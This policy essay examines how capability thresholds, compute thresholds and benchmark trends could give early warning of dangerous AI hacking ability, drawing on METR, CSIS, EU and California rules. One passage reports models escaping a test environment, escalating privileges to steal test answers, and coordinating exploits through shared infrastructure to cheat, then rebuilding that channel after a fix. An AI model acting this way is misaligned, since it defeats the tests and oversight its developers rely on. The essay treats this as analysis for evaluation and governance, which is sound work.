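Thorough dangerous-capability evaluations are expensive, and a small developer whose models are much less capable than the best may not need them yet. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from METR, which evaluates frontier models, gives such developers a cheaper way to tell when they need thorough evaluations.

The developer runs standard benchmarks and compares the results with two kinds of threshold. The General Capability Threshold covers broad skills such as mathematics and programming, and the developer sets it below the level of the best models of early 2024. The Pre-Hazard Thresholds cover skills closer to the danger, such as understanding laboratory procedures or finding flaws in code. If a model reaches any threshold, or has had special training on chemical or biological data, the stricter "frontier measures"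 take effect immediately, and the responsible team tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the company. Until then, the developer updates the auditor every three to six months on its scores and on when it expects to reach a threshold.

Under the frontier measures, the developer looks for tasks that any model with the dangerous capability could do, and tries hard to get the model to do them. If the model can't, the developer has good evidence that the capability is absent. This applies the "but for" test. The developer repeats the process at least every six months, and whenever effective compute has grown fourfold since the last evaluated model. Before each larger training run, a third party has to approve a written argument that the run won't cross a dangerous threshold for which safeguards are missing.

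METR also distinguishes two test scores that other policies tend to merge. The developer is confident that a model scoring below the "early warning threshold" lacks the dangerous capability. The "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. If these were 40% and 75%, a model scoring 60% would fall between them, and the developer would need better evidence to decide whether it had the capability.

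The template leaves the pass marks blank. Its reference scores all come from 2024 models, such as GPT-4o's 57.4% on a test of laboratory procedures where human experts scored 79%. Old reference points are acceptable here because a mark based on the latest models would rise every few months. A developer could then still count as "behind the frontier" while its models became as dangerous as the previous year's best. METR concedes that simple benchmarks are only a rough stand-in for risky capabilities.

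### Ladders and gates

All these schemes look mainly at the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts with the person who would use it. It defines a gate as the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and a ladder as everything the actor can use to get there, including money, expertise, materials and access. Each actor already has part of the ladder, and AI may supply some of what is missing. The height of a gate reflects how hard it is to reach, not how severe the harm would be.

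A single model can therefore be close to one gate and far from another. For example, a good explanation of uranium enrichment could help a state with a civilian nuclear industry more than a novice who has no centrifuges. CSIS wants evaluators to name the harm and the actor, then identify which bottleneck the model weakens and how much faster, larger, more reliable or better hidden the harm becomes. It also wants them to record what human help is still needed, what physical obstacles remain, and whether the same skill would help defenders.

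Two biology studies that CSIS cites show why the remaining obstacles matter. In one, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. An evaluator who counted protocol writing as the last step before a weapon would have warned too early. Hacking involves fewer physical obstacles, and a model may complete most of the steps itself.

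This approach makes verification demanding because an inspector can't test every group that might use a model. She would need an agreed set of reference actors, such as a novice, an expert and a well-funded criminal group, and would have to measure what each could do with and without the model.

### An example: autonomous cyberattack

The following hypothetical scheme splits OpenAI's Critical hacking level into precursors. The actor is someone with ordinary computing skills and a good budget, and the harm is a break-in at a well-defended organisation.

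| Zone | What the system can do | What this triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write and repair ordinary software; use computer tools over several steps | Routine testing; results go to a safety institute |
| 2 | Recognise familiar kinds of flaw in unfamiliar software; work towards a goal for hours and recover from mistakes | More frequent testing; a forecast of when zone 3 will arrive |
| 3 | Find unknown flaws in realistic test systems with a person's guidance | Outside testers; tighter security for the weights; no larger training run without a third party's approval |
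| 4 | Carry out a whole attack alone in a realistic, defended test network | Immediate notice to government; a halt until safeguards are ready |
| Red line | Do the same against many well-defended real systems | The capability threshold itself |

The forecasts and the third-party approval come from METR's template. The halt is OpenAI's own rule for Critical, moved one zone earlier.

Fried reported that Astra found and chained two unknown flaws, which would put it in zone 3 or 4, depending on how much help it had. Other OpenAI models had arguably already gone further. On 21 July 2026, 17 days before the Astra announcement, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. According to CSIS, the models escaped their test environment through an unknown flaw, gained wider privileges and moved between systems to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI said Astra was not involved, but under a scheme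 that covered the company's whole programme, the incident would still have triggered the zone 4 response before anyone finished testing Astra.

Before the break-in, according to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI noticed after this caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, the models had rebuilt their coordination channel, which they later used during the break-in. A table like the one above might have led OpenAI to treat the outage as a warning sign. But it might not have helped, since a list of hacking skills would not necessarily include models cooperating to cheat.

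### Do capabilities arrive in a fixed order?

Some precursors are necessary by definition. For example, a model that can't use a computer can't break into one on its own. But skills this basic give little warning, because every frontier model already has them. More specific skills would give a better-timed warning, but it is harder to be sure that an attack needs them. People usually learn to exploit known flaws before they learn to find new ones, but a model might learn both in the same round of training or in the opposite order. CSIS points out that training favours skills whose results are easy to check, such as coding, so a model's mix of skills need not resemble a human apprentice's.

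Even if models enter the zones in order, the intervals between them may be too short for a developer to detect each zone separately. If a model enters zones 2, 3 and 4 during one long training run, a developer that tests only at the end will discover all three at once.

A model can also skip a precursor by taking another route. For example, someone who obtains a valid password does not need to find a flaw in the software. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical with either of two kinds of attacking ability, and a skill that is essential for one may be unnecessary for the other. Evaluators therefore have to apply the "but for" test to each route separately, much as the IAEA's acquisition path analysis lists several ways to reach bomb-ready metal. If they overlook a route, they cannot rule it out by showing that the model lacks a precursor to a different one.

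Tools or a human helper can also supply a missing skill. A model that loses track of long tasks can keep notes in a file, and a model that is poor at one kind of analysis can call a program that does it well. OpenAI's definition therefore refers to a "tool-augmented model", and Google DeepMind tries to test its models with the kind of extra software and computing time that users are likely to give them. The precursors in the table likewise belong to the whole system. This makes them harder to check, because a verifier can't know which tools will exist a few months after the test.

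These objections apply more strongly to a single precursor than to a group of them. In the earlier hypothetical set of 200 training runs, 10 will cross the threshold. If tests detect a given precursor in 95% of those 10 and in 40% of the other 190, that precursor alone flags about 86 runs, 76 of them harmless. If there are four such precursors and they vary independently, tests detect all four in about 8 of the 10 dangerous runs (0.95⁴ × 10) and in about 5 of the harmless ones (0.4⁴ × 190). An alarm that requires all four is right about 63% of the time, compared with 11% for an alarm based on one.

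That calculation overstates how well the method works. Skills tend to improve together as models become generally more capable, so four precursors may carry hardly more information than two. Requiring all four also misses about two dangerous runs, and a model that reaches the dangerous capability by an unlisted route may never show the full set. A sensible rule would start closer testing when a few precursors appear and reserve the most demanding measures for particular combinations. OpenAI already singles out the combination of strong hacking skill and the ability to work for a long time without direction, because a model with both might escape OpenAI's controls and undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

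### Who agrees on the list?

Pistillo and Stix want the safety institutes to coordinate one list for all the companies that signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies' policies still differ. For hacking, OpenAI has two levels, Google DeepMind has one with an alert threshold below it, and Anthropic's policy has none. Each company also writes and revises its own policy, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Many of the changes had reasonable explanations, but a verifier can't hold a company to a threshold that the company is free to change.

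With a shared list, news that a company has reached a late zone could push its competitors to hurry. Pistillo and Stix take this worry seriously and answer that a neutral institute could keep the information confidential. This may work between companies in one country, but a government is unlikely to see a rival's institute as neutral. Rival governments would have to negotiate the list themselves, and each would be tempted to leave out the skills in which it was ahead.

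### The comparison with nuclear latency

Nuclear latency is how close a state without a bomb is to being able to build one. It resembles the pre-threshold stage and has some of the same problems. A state can choose between uranium and plutonium, buy parts it can't make, and hide a plant. Experts also dispute how much material a bomb needs, as in the argument over the significant quantity.

Every route to a nuclear weapon passes through plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Physics also fixes much of the distance between steps, so engineers in any country would calculate the same amount of additional centrifuge work to bring uranium from 60% to 90%. Anthropic tried to state a comparable distance for AI with its sixfold buffer but could not do so with confidence.

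AI may shorten some of the steps to a nuclear weapon, but a state would still need nuclear material, which the IAEA could still look for. CSIS cites David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argued in 2025 that AI could make specialist knowledge less of a barrier for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian reactors.

A state can also stay just short of building a bomb for years, because going further takes a deliberate programme. An AI developer may cross a threshold without deciding to, because general training in coding can move a model through several zones of the hacking table while its developers are trying to build a better programming assistant.

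## How much warning does training compute give?

Developers plan large training runs deliberately, even though the resulting model can cross a capability threshold by accident. Anyone who knows the planned model size and amount of data can estimate the training compute before the run begins, when there is no model to test.

### Estimating a run before it starts

For a common type of language model, the estimate is a single multiplication:

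C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model weights), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 reflects the work per parameter for each token: about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those. A model that uses all of its 400 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs

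6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was trained with a similar amount of compute, 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept both this formula and a calculation based on hardware, in which the developer multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach. Suppose 100,000 chips each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

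The largest data centres are now much faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If all of it worked on one model at the same rate, it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 46 hours. A data centre this size takes about two years to build, so outsiders get a long warning that somebody will be able to train very large models, but a particular run may last only days.

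### What scaling laws predict

Regulators care about the total because of scaling laws, which relate a model's average prediction error to its training compute. Developers measure how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. In one family of models after another, the error has fallen along a smooth curve:

error = E + k × C^(−a)

E is the error that would remain after unlimited training, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Developers estimate E, k and a from small runs. Suppose the avoidable part of the error is 0.30 after a run of 10²³ FLOP and falls by 30% with every tenfold increase in compute. The developer can then expect about 0.21 at 10²⁴, 0.15 at 10²⁵ and 0.10 at 10²⁶, having forecast its largest run from runs that used at most a thousandth as much compute.

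The error that the scaling law predicts is an average over all the test text, and hardly any of that text is about breaking into a defended network. A model's hacking skill could improve a great deal without noticeably changing the average. Gradual progress on the single steps of a long task can also turn a nearly useless attacker into a dangerous one, and the scaling law doesn't predict when this will happen. If a break-in takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 36%.

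Training compute is only a rough guide even to broad ability. Epoch AI estimated models' training compute from their benchmark scores, and its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure.

A model trained with more compute can even be worse at a particular skill. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI found its GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, an update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

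### Compute thresholds in law

| Rule | Compute trigger | Notice of a training run | What the regulator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of passing the line, or of knowing that the model will pass it | Can demand documents and test the model; cannot measure compute independently |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Relies on what developers publish and report |
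| US federal law | None in force | None | Nothing based on compute |

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with compute above its threshold poses "systemic risk". The provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Article 52* page shows that the duty to notify was still in the consolidated text of July 2026. The Commission expects companies to estimate total training compute before pre-training begins and to give notice if the estimate is above the threshold. A company with a lower estimate must keep tracking its compute for as long as it develops the model.

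How much warning this gives depends on the size of the run. If a company made its estimate on the day it started training and notified the Commission on the last permitted day, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP using all of Colossus 2 would finish 12 days before the notice. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 96 days, leaving 82 days of pre-training after the notice. The duty applies to companies that put models on the EU market, so it may not cover a model trained purely for internal use.

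The declared total has to include the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating any private synthetic data, including discarded samples. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model that the new one learns from. The Commission allows an error of 30%, so a company could in good faith report 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model whose actual total was 10²⁵.

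A company whose model is over the compute threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative, whatever its compute, if it judges the model to be as capable or influential as the most advanced ones. This could catch a dangerous model below the threshold if the Commission knows about it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit is small, with 36 people a few days before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

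The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one group of requests about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. Neither description includes compute totals.

The Commission could ask for a company's compute records, but it would still be relying on the company's own figures. Testing the model wouldn't confirm those figures, because performance tracks compute only loosely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible checks on AI hardware, found that the EU, the United States and a third jurisdiction all relied on self-reported compute. None had an independent technical way to check a reported total or detect an unreported training run.

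California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition helps determine which developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents. These developers do not have to tell the state when they start a training run.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert review. The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10²⁶ in under 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a replacement.

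Proposals for international agreements differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which set compute thresholds. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the two most permissive would ban them above 10²⁷, a thousand times as much. The strictest also has a separate limit of 10²³ for post-training, the work done on a model after pre-training.

### The same capability for less compute

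*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and any model that developers can train below the threshold must be harmless. Spreading training across many small sites could undermine the first condition, and better training methods and data could undermine the second by reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

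Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and the requirement falls threefold a year. It would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. Developers could train a model with the capability using compute below California's threshold almost immediately, and below the EU's after about 25 months.

Several estimates are close to that rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that figure alongside two others. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months (a factor of 2.8 a year), and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses fourfold a year.

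The true rate may be much faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold, the compute needed for the capability in the example would drop below the EU's line in a year. At twofold it would take 40 months, and at fiftyfold 7 months. The author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", for good reason. Companies rarely publish their training compute, benchmarks become too easy after a few years, and some estimates are based on a handful of models.

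MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has reached each capability level with the least compute so far. Regulators need to know how soon others can reproduce a known danger with little compute, and this measure comes closer to showing that. But the headline figure depends on how much weight the author chose to give each level, so it works better as a warning about how fast progress could be than as a central estimate.

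Some of the gains may not help small developers. Epoch AI discusses a study that found the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to be 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that when a method's advantage depends on scale, a test at one scale does not show its benefit at another. If most progress comes from such methods, someone with a few hundred chips gains much less than the headline rates suggest. This is less reassuring about a company training a model with just under 10²⁵ FLOP, because such methods already work well at that scale.

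### Skills gained outside the main run

The 6ND formula covers only pre-training. The EU also counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, which the company may not know until later. Suppose a company plans 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold, so it owes no notice at the start. Months later it decides to add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, which takes the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The Commission then learns about the model when the model's hacking ability may be rising fastest.

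Outsiders can't easily estimate post-training compute. Epoch AI finds too little public data to work out a trend in it, and doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The largest training run Epoch knew of in mid-2026 was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only slightly more than its estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Either the largest runs had stopped growing at their earlier pace of fivefold a year, or companies had stopped revealing enough for anyone to estimate their size. In both cases, the public figures were of little use for predicting how much hacking ability would improve by the summer of 2026.

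A user can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute on each problem. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a 400-billion-parameter model that writes 10 million tokens while looking for a software flaw uses about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of finding a usable flaw, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Together they use 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/15,000 of the compute used to train the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing training-compute thresholds and found that none attaches any duty to compute used in this way.

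Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. A model trained on genetic or protein data might help design a dangerous pathogen without being large or able to hold a conversation. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it found none in biology. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU's rules for general-purpose models exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks, however much compute was used to train them.

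### Compute as a filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses. They defend a more modest approach, which uses compute to choose whom to examine and other evidence to judge how dangerous the model is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that such a filter places little burden on the industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so only once or twice a year. The filter can also trigger an audit before a run starts.

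*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that dangerous-capability evaluations miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test for. A large training run deserves attention even if nobody can name the danger in advance. This is a strong argument for some trigger based on size, but regulators still need another basis for deciding where to set the threshold and how long to keep it.

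By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be above it. The 33 include the original GPT-4 of 2023, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI has not rated any of its models on that list Critical for hacking, a level that Astra was the first to reach. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. If the Commission's evaluation unit still had 36 people, that would be about 3 to 8.5 models per person.

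A threshold of 10²⁶ would stay manageable for longer, but not for very long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 (10 to 80, depending on the scenario) and more than 200 by 2030. It counts a model and its later post-trained versions as one, so a regulator that had to examine each version would have more work.

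The filter also misses capable models. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, using less training compute. Epoch AI's list includes o1 but no DeepSeek model.

Regulators could adjust the compute threshold, but its two purposes require opposite adjustments. To keep covering only the leading developers, they would have to raise it as the largest training runs grow, about fivefold a year on the trend since 2020. But training also becomes more efficient, so they would have to cut it to about a third of its value each year, in the example above, to keep catching the same dangerous capability. Starting from 10²⁶, the threshold after two years would need to be 2.5 × 10²⁷ for the first purpose and 1.1 × 10²⁵ for the second, a 225-fold gap that would grow another fifteenfold each year.

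The EU's definition of systemic risk is closer to the first purpose, because it refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Al Ramiah and colleagues lean towards the second, proposing that experts lower the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before.

A regulator could use both thresholds, requiring a full examination of models above the higher one and a short report with standard test scores for models between the two. This would suit the evidence better than a single threshold, but the lower group would keep growing and eventually include many harmless models.

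The Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. Its priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. In September, *Beyond Training* still gave the threshold as 10²⁵.

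For now, regulators can use training compute to identify fairly well which companies can train frontier models, though most could name those companies without it. Compute is a poor measure of which models above a compute threshold are more dangerous, and each year it becomes less reliable for ruling out danger in models below the threshold.

### Compute and the significant quantity

Nuclear inspectors work with a fixed threshold, which the IAEA sets at 8 kg of plutonium. Critics think this is two to eight times too high, but the amount needed for a bomb doesn't change from year to year. If it fell to a third of its value each year, the 8 kg would become 2.7 kg after one year, 0.9 kg after two and 0.3 kg after three. Inspectors would have to keep redesigning their sampling plans, and stores they had once judged too small to matter would become dangerous even if nothing in them changed.

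An inspector who doubts a declaration of plutonium can also weigh the material again later, whereas once a training run ends, only records and the finished weights remain. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% in the accounts of a large reprocessing plant, while the Commission allows a 30% error in a company's estimate of its own training compute.

A developer with seven-eighths of the compute it needs for a dangerous capability can get there without acquiring more, by waiting for training methods to become more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the wait is about six weeks. By contrast, a state that has 7 kg of plutonium and needs 8 has to produce, buy or steal another kilogram, which gives inspectors a chance to notice.

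## Can test results show that a capability is approaching?

A regulator can use compute figures to decide which models to examine more closely. To find out how well a model can hack, testers have to give it hacking tasks and record what it does. If they repeat this with successive models and the scores rise, the trend may show that a dangerous capability is approaching.

### How testers build an evaluation

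Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might use the AI system to cause harm, what that harm would be, and which part of the work the system would have to do. For example, a small criminal group with ordinary computing skills might use the system to take over a company's network. Testers can't let the system attack a real company, so they choose tasks that stand in for the attack.

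The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models with two kinds of hacking task, described in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it has to find and carry out a whole attack on its own against a simulated network of several machines.

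The testers then decide which tools the model gets, how long it may work and how many attempts it has. These choices, called elicitation, can change the result a great deal. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave one open model a set of real software repairs. It solved about 7% of them on a single attempt and 24% at least once in eight attempts, but it solved none in all eight. The 24% figure is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying.

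A human baseline makes a test score easier to interpret. AISI sorts its challenges by the skill a person would need, from technical non-expert to expert. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. That year, a model also completed for the first time an expert-level task that could require up to ten years of experience.

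Finally, someone has to set a pass mark, the score at which the developer or regulator will act. This takes the most judgement, because nobody knows exactly which score in a simulated network corresponds to success in a real one.

### Why a graded score gives more warning

A tester can record only whether an attack succeeded, or also how far it got. Suppose the model in the earlier example of a 20-step break-in must complete each step before it can try the next. The two scores then behave very differently:

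| Chance of success at each step | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 12% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 36% | 12.2 |

Suppose testers make ten attempts with each new model. If they count only complete attacks, they will probably see none until the model completes each step about 90% of the time, and the ability will then seem to appear suddenly. The average number of steps completed starts rising much earlier.

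Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed AISI's Cooling Tower range on 3 of 10 attempts. Every other model had failed every attempt, and those failures alone gave no sign that any model was getting close. Other tests use finer scales. ExploitBench, for example, grades a model's attacks on a piece of browser software by how many of 16 successive powers the model gains over the program. A graded score can still mislead if the last step is much harder than the rest, since a model may improve steadily and then get stuck.

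### Testing a model before it is finished

A model that has just finished pre-training is awkward to test. It can continue a text, but it has had little practice following instructions or using tools in the format that most tests require.

Qin and colleagues, from Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, worked around this by presenting the test as a text to continue. They show the unfinished model the opening of a log of another model working on the same task, after checking that the opening doesn't give away the solution. The unfinished model then writes the next entries, and software runs each command and adds the result to the log.

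The developers used this method on nine saved versions of a model they were training. The model could solve 10% of the software repairs by the end of the second of five training stages and 27% by the end of the third. The last two stages together added only about three points. During the third stage, the developers introduced logs of agents at work and let the model read much longer texts. They made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

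An inspector who knew only the amount of training compute would have had no reason to expect a jump at that point. Knowing when the developer planned to change the training data would have helped more. The early scores also had some predictive value, because the ranking of models stayed the same after Qin and colleagues gave each the same short round of further training. But the scores measured software repair, and hacking skill may develop differently.

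### Forecasts from small models

Tests on small models can provide evidence before a large training run starts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes a method that Snell and colleagues published in 2024. They fine-tuned small models, giving them a short round of extra training on a particular task, which makes an ability appear in weaker models than would otherwise have it. By measuring this shift, they could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a factor of four is about ten months of growth.

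Chance makes such forecasts less certain. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared training runs of several small model sizes, with ten runs per size, each started from a different random seed. The same ability appeared at different points in different runs, and never appeared in some runs of the smaller models. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. If a developer trains one small model and finds no sign of an ability, the developer may just have been unlucky, and a larger model could still acquire it.

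Researchers can also look inside a model for the beginnings of a skill. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) found that, in five series of small public models, a component that tracks the previous word developed one saved version before the models learned to copy repeated random sequences. To forecast hacking this way, researchers would first have to know which component to watch, and hacking is far more complicated than copying.

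### Forecasts from past trends

Outsiders usually have no access to a developer's small models, so they have to extend trends in published scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six ways of doing this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They fitted each method to the older models in a set of 38 and checked its predictions against the newer ones.

The best method estimated a model's overall ability from its release date, then used that estimate to predict its score on a particular benchmark. Its typical error for the leading models was about 8 percentage points. The error was nearly 10 points for a similar method based on public ratings of chatbots, and more than 10 for the best method that started from training compute. Release dates may work better than compute because they also reflect improvements in training methods.

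In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues used the chatbot ratings to forecast that the best systems would solve 66% of Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, by January 2026. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum, but it was announced in April 2026, three months after the target date, so its score is not an exact test of the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned, though, that their method might be too conservative because it ignored the gains from letting models compute for longer on each problem.

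An error of 10 points matters if the warning period is short. In the earlier hypothetical case, where scores rise by 4 points a month, that error amounts to two and a half months.

### Twelve months of warning, or six

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the record rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, to June 2026. A developer could use such a trend to set an alert threshold:

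warning time = points between the alert and capability thresholds ÷ points gained per year

If scores rise 14 points a year, an alert threshold set 14 points below the danger level gives twelve months' warning. If the rate doubles to 28 points a year, perhaps because AI systems do more of the research, the same threshold gives six. A developer that tests every three months and needs two months to prepare safeguards would have at least seven months to spare in the first case, but could have only one in the second.

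The rate of progress on this index has already more than doubled once. Models without long reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, and at that rate 14 points would have given 28 months of warning. On the older trend, the record would have been about 144 in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5. Epoch AI examined four measures of progress in an April 2026 report and found a similar acceleration in some of the others.

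Epoch AI also made a forecast from the newer trend by fitting a straight line to the scores of 13 record-setting models, ending with Claude Fable 5. All 13 are within about 2.2 points of the line, or roughly two months of progress, but this overstates the method's accuracy because the line was fitted to those same models. For 1 January 2027, nearly seven months after Claude Fable 5, the forecast is 170, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. A model at the top of that range would be more than five months ahead of the trend, which would shorten a twelve-month warning by nearly half.

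A general index does not measure any particular danger. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its field, so a model trained mainly for hacking could stay below the alert threshold. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not how much better, and that a small rise could reflect a large gain in real ability or almost none. To use the index to warn about hacking, a regulator would have to find out how hacking ability has varied with the index so far and keep checking that the relationship holds.

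### How late do tests detect a crossing?

Even if a forecast of progress is right, tests may detect a dangerous AI system late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled this delay mathematically, with all dangers on a single scale from 0 to 10. In their model, an AI system's true level of danger rises over time, and testers can't see it directly. The tests have a sensitivity at each level of the scale, and the testers' estimate is the highest level at which a test has detected danger. The tests never give false alarms, so the estimate can't be higher than the true level.

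If the sensitivity is the same at every level, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing of a threshold is

P(missed) = e^(−k × d)

where k is the sensitivity and d is how far the true level has risen past the threshold. With a sensitivity of 2, the chance of having missed the crossing one level later is about 14%. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it is 61%. The average gap between the estimate and the true level settles at about 1/k, which is half a level for the strong tests and two levels for the weak ones.

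In the simulations, the threshold was at level 5 and the danger rose by one level per time step. When the tests detected the crossing, the strong ones did so an average of 0.5 steps after it happened, and the weak ones 1.5 steps after. If each step took four months, those delays would be two months and six months. In just under 10% of cases, the weak tests never detected the crossing.

Bova and colleagues then sharply reduced the tests' sensitivity above level 6, as might happen if evaluators couldn't afford to build harder tests. The strong tests now missed the crossing in about 10% of cases and the weak ones in about 40%. When the threshold was above the point where sensitivity dropped, both missed the crossing in more than 80% of cases.

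All these delays start when the system becomes dangerous, so testers need to detect a lower level of capability to get an earlier warning. If they set an alert threshold one level below the capability threshold, the same formula gives the strong tests an 86% chance of detecting that lower level before the system becomes dangerous, and the weak tests a 39% chance.

Bova and colleagues advise evaluators to divide a limited budget between tests near the current level of danger and harder tests around the danger threshold. If evaluators build only the nearer tests, their estimate of the danger falls further and further behind the actual level. They can't see the trend towards the threshold if they test only around it, and may think the threshold is a long way off. Developers may also spend less on new tests when competition is fierce, just as their models are becoming more dangerous.

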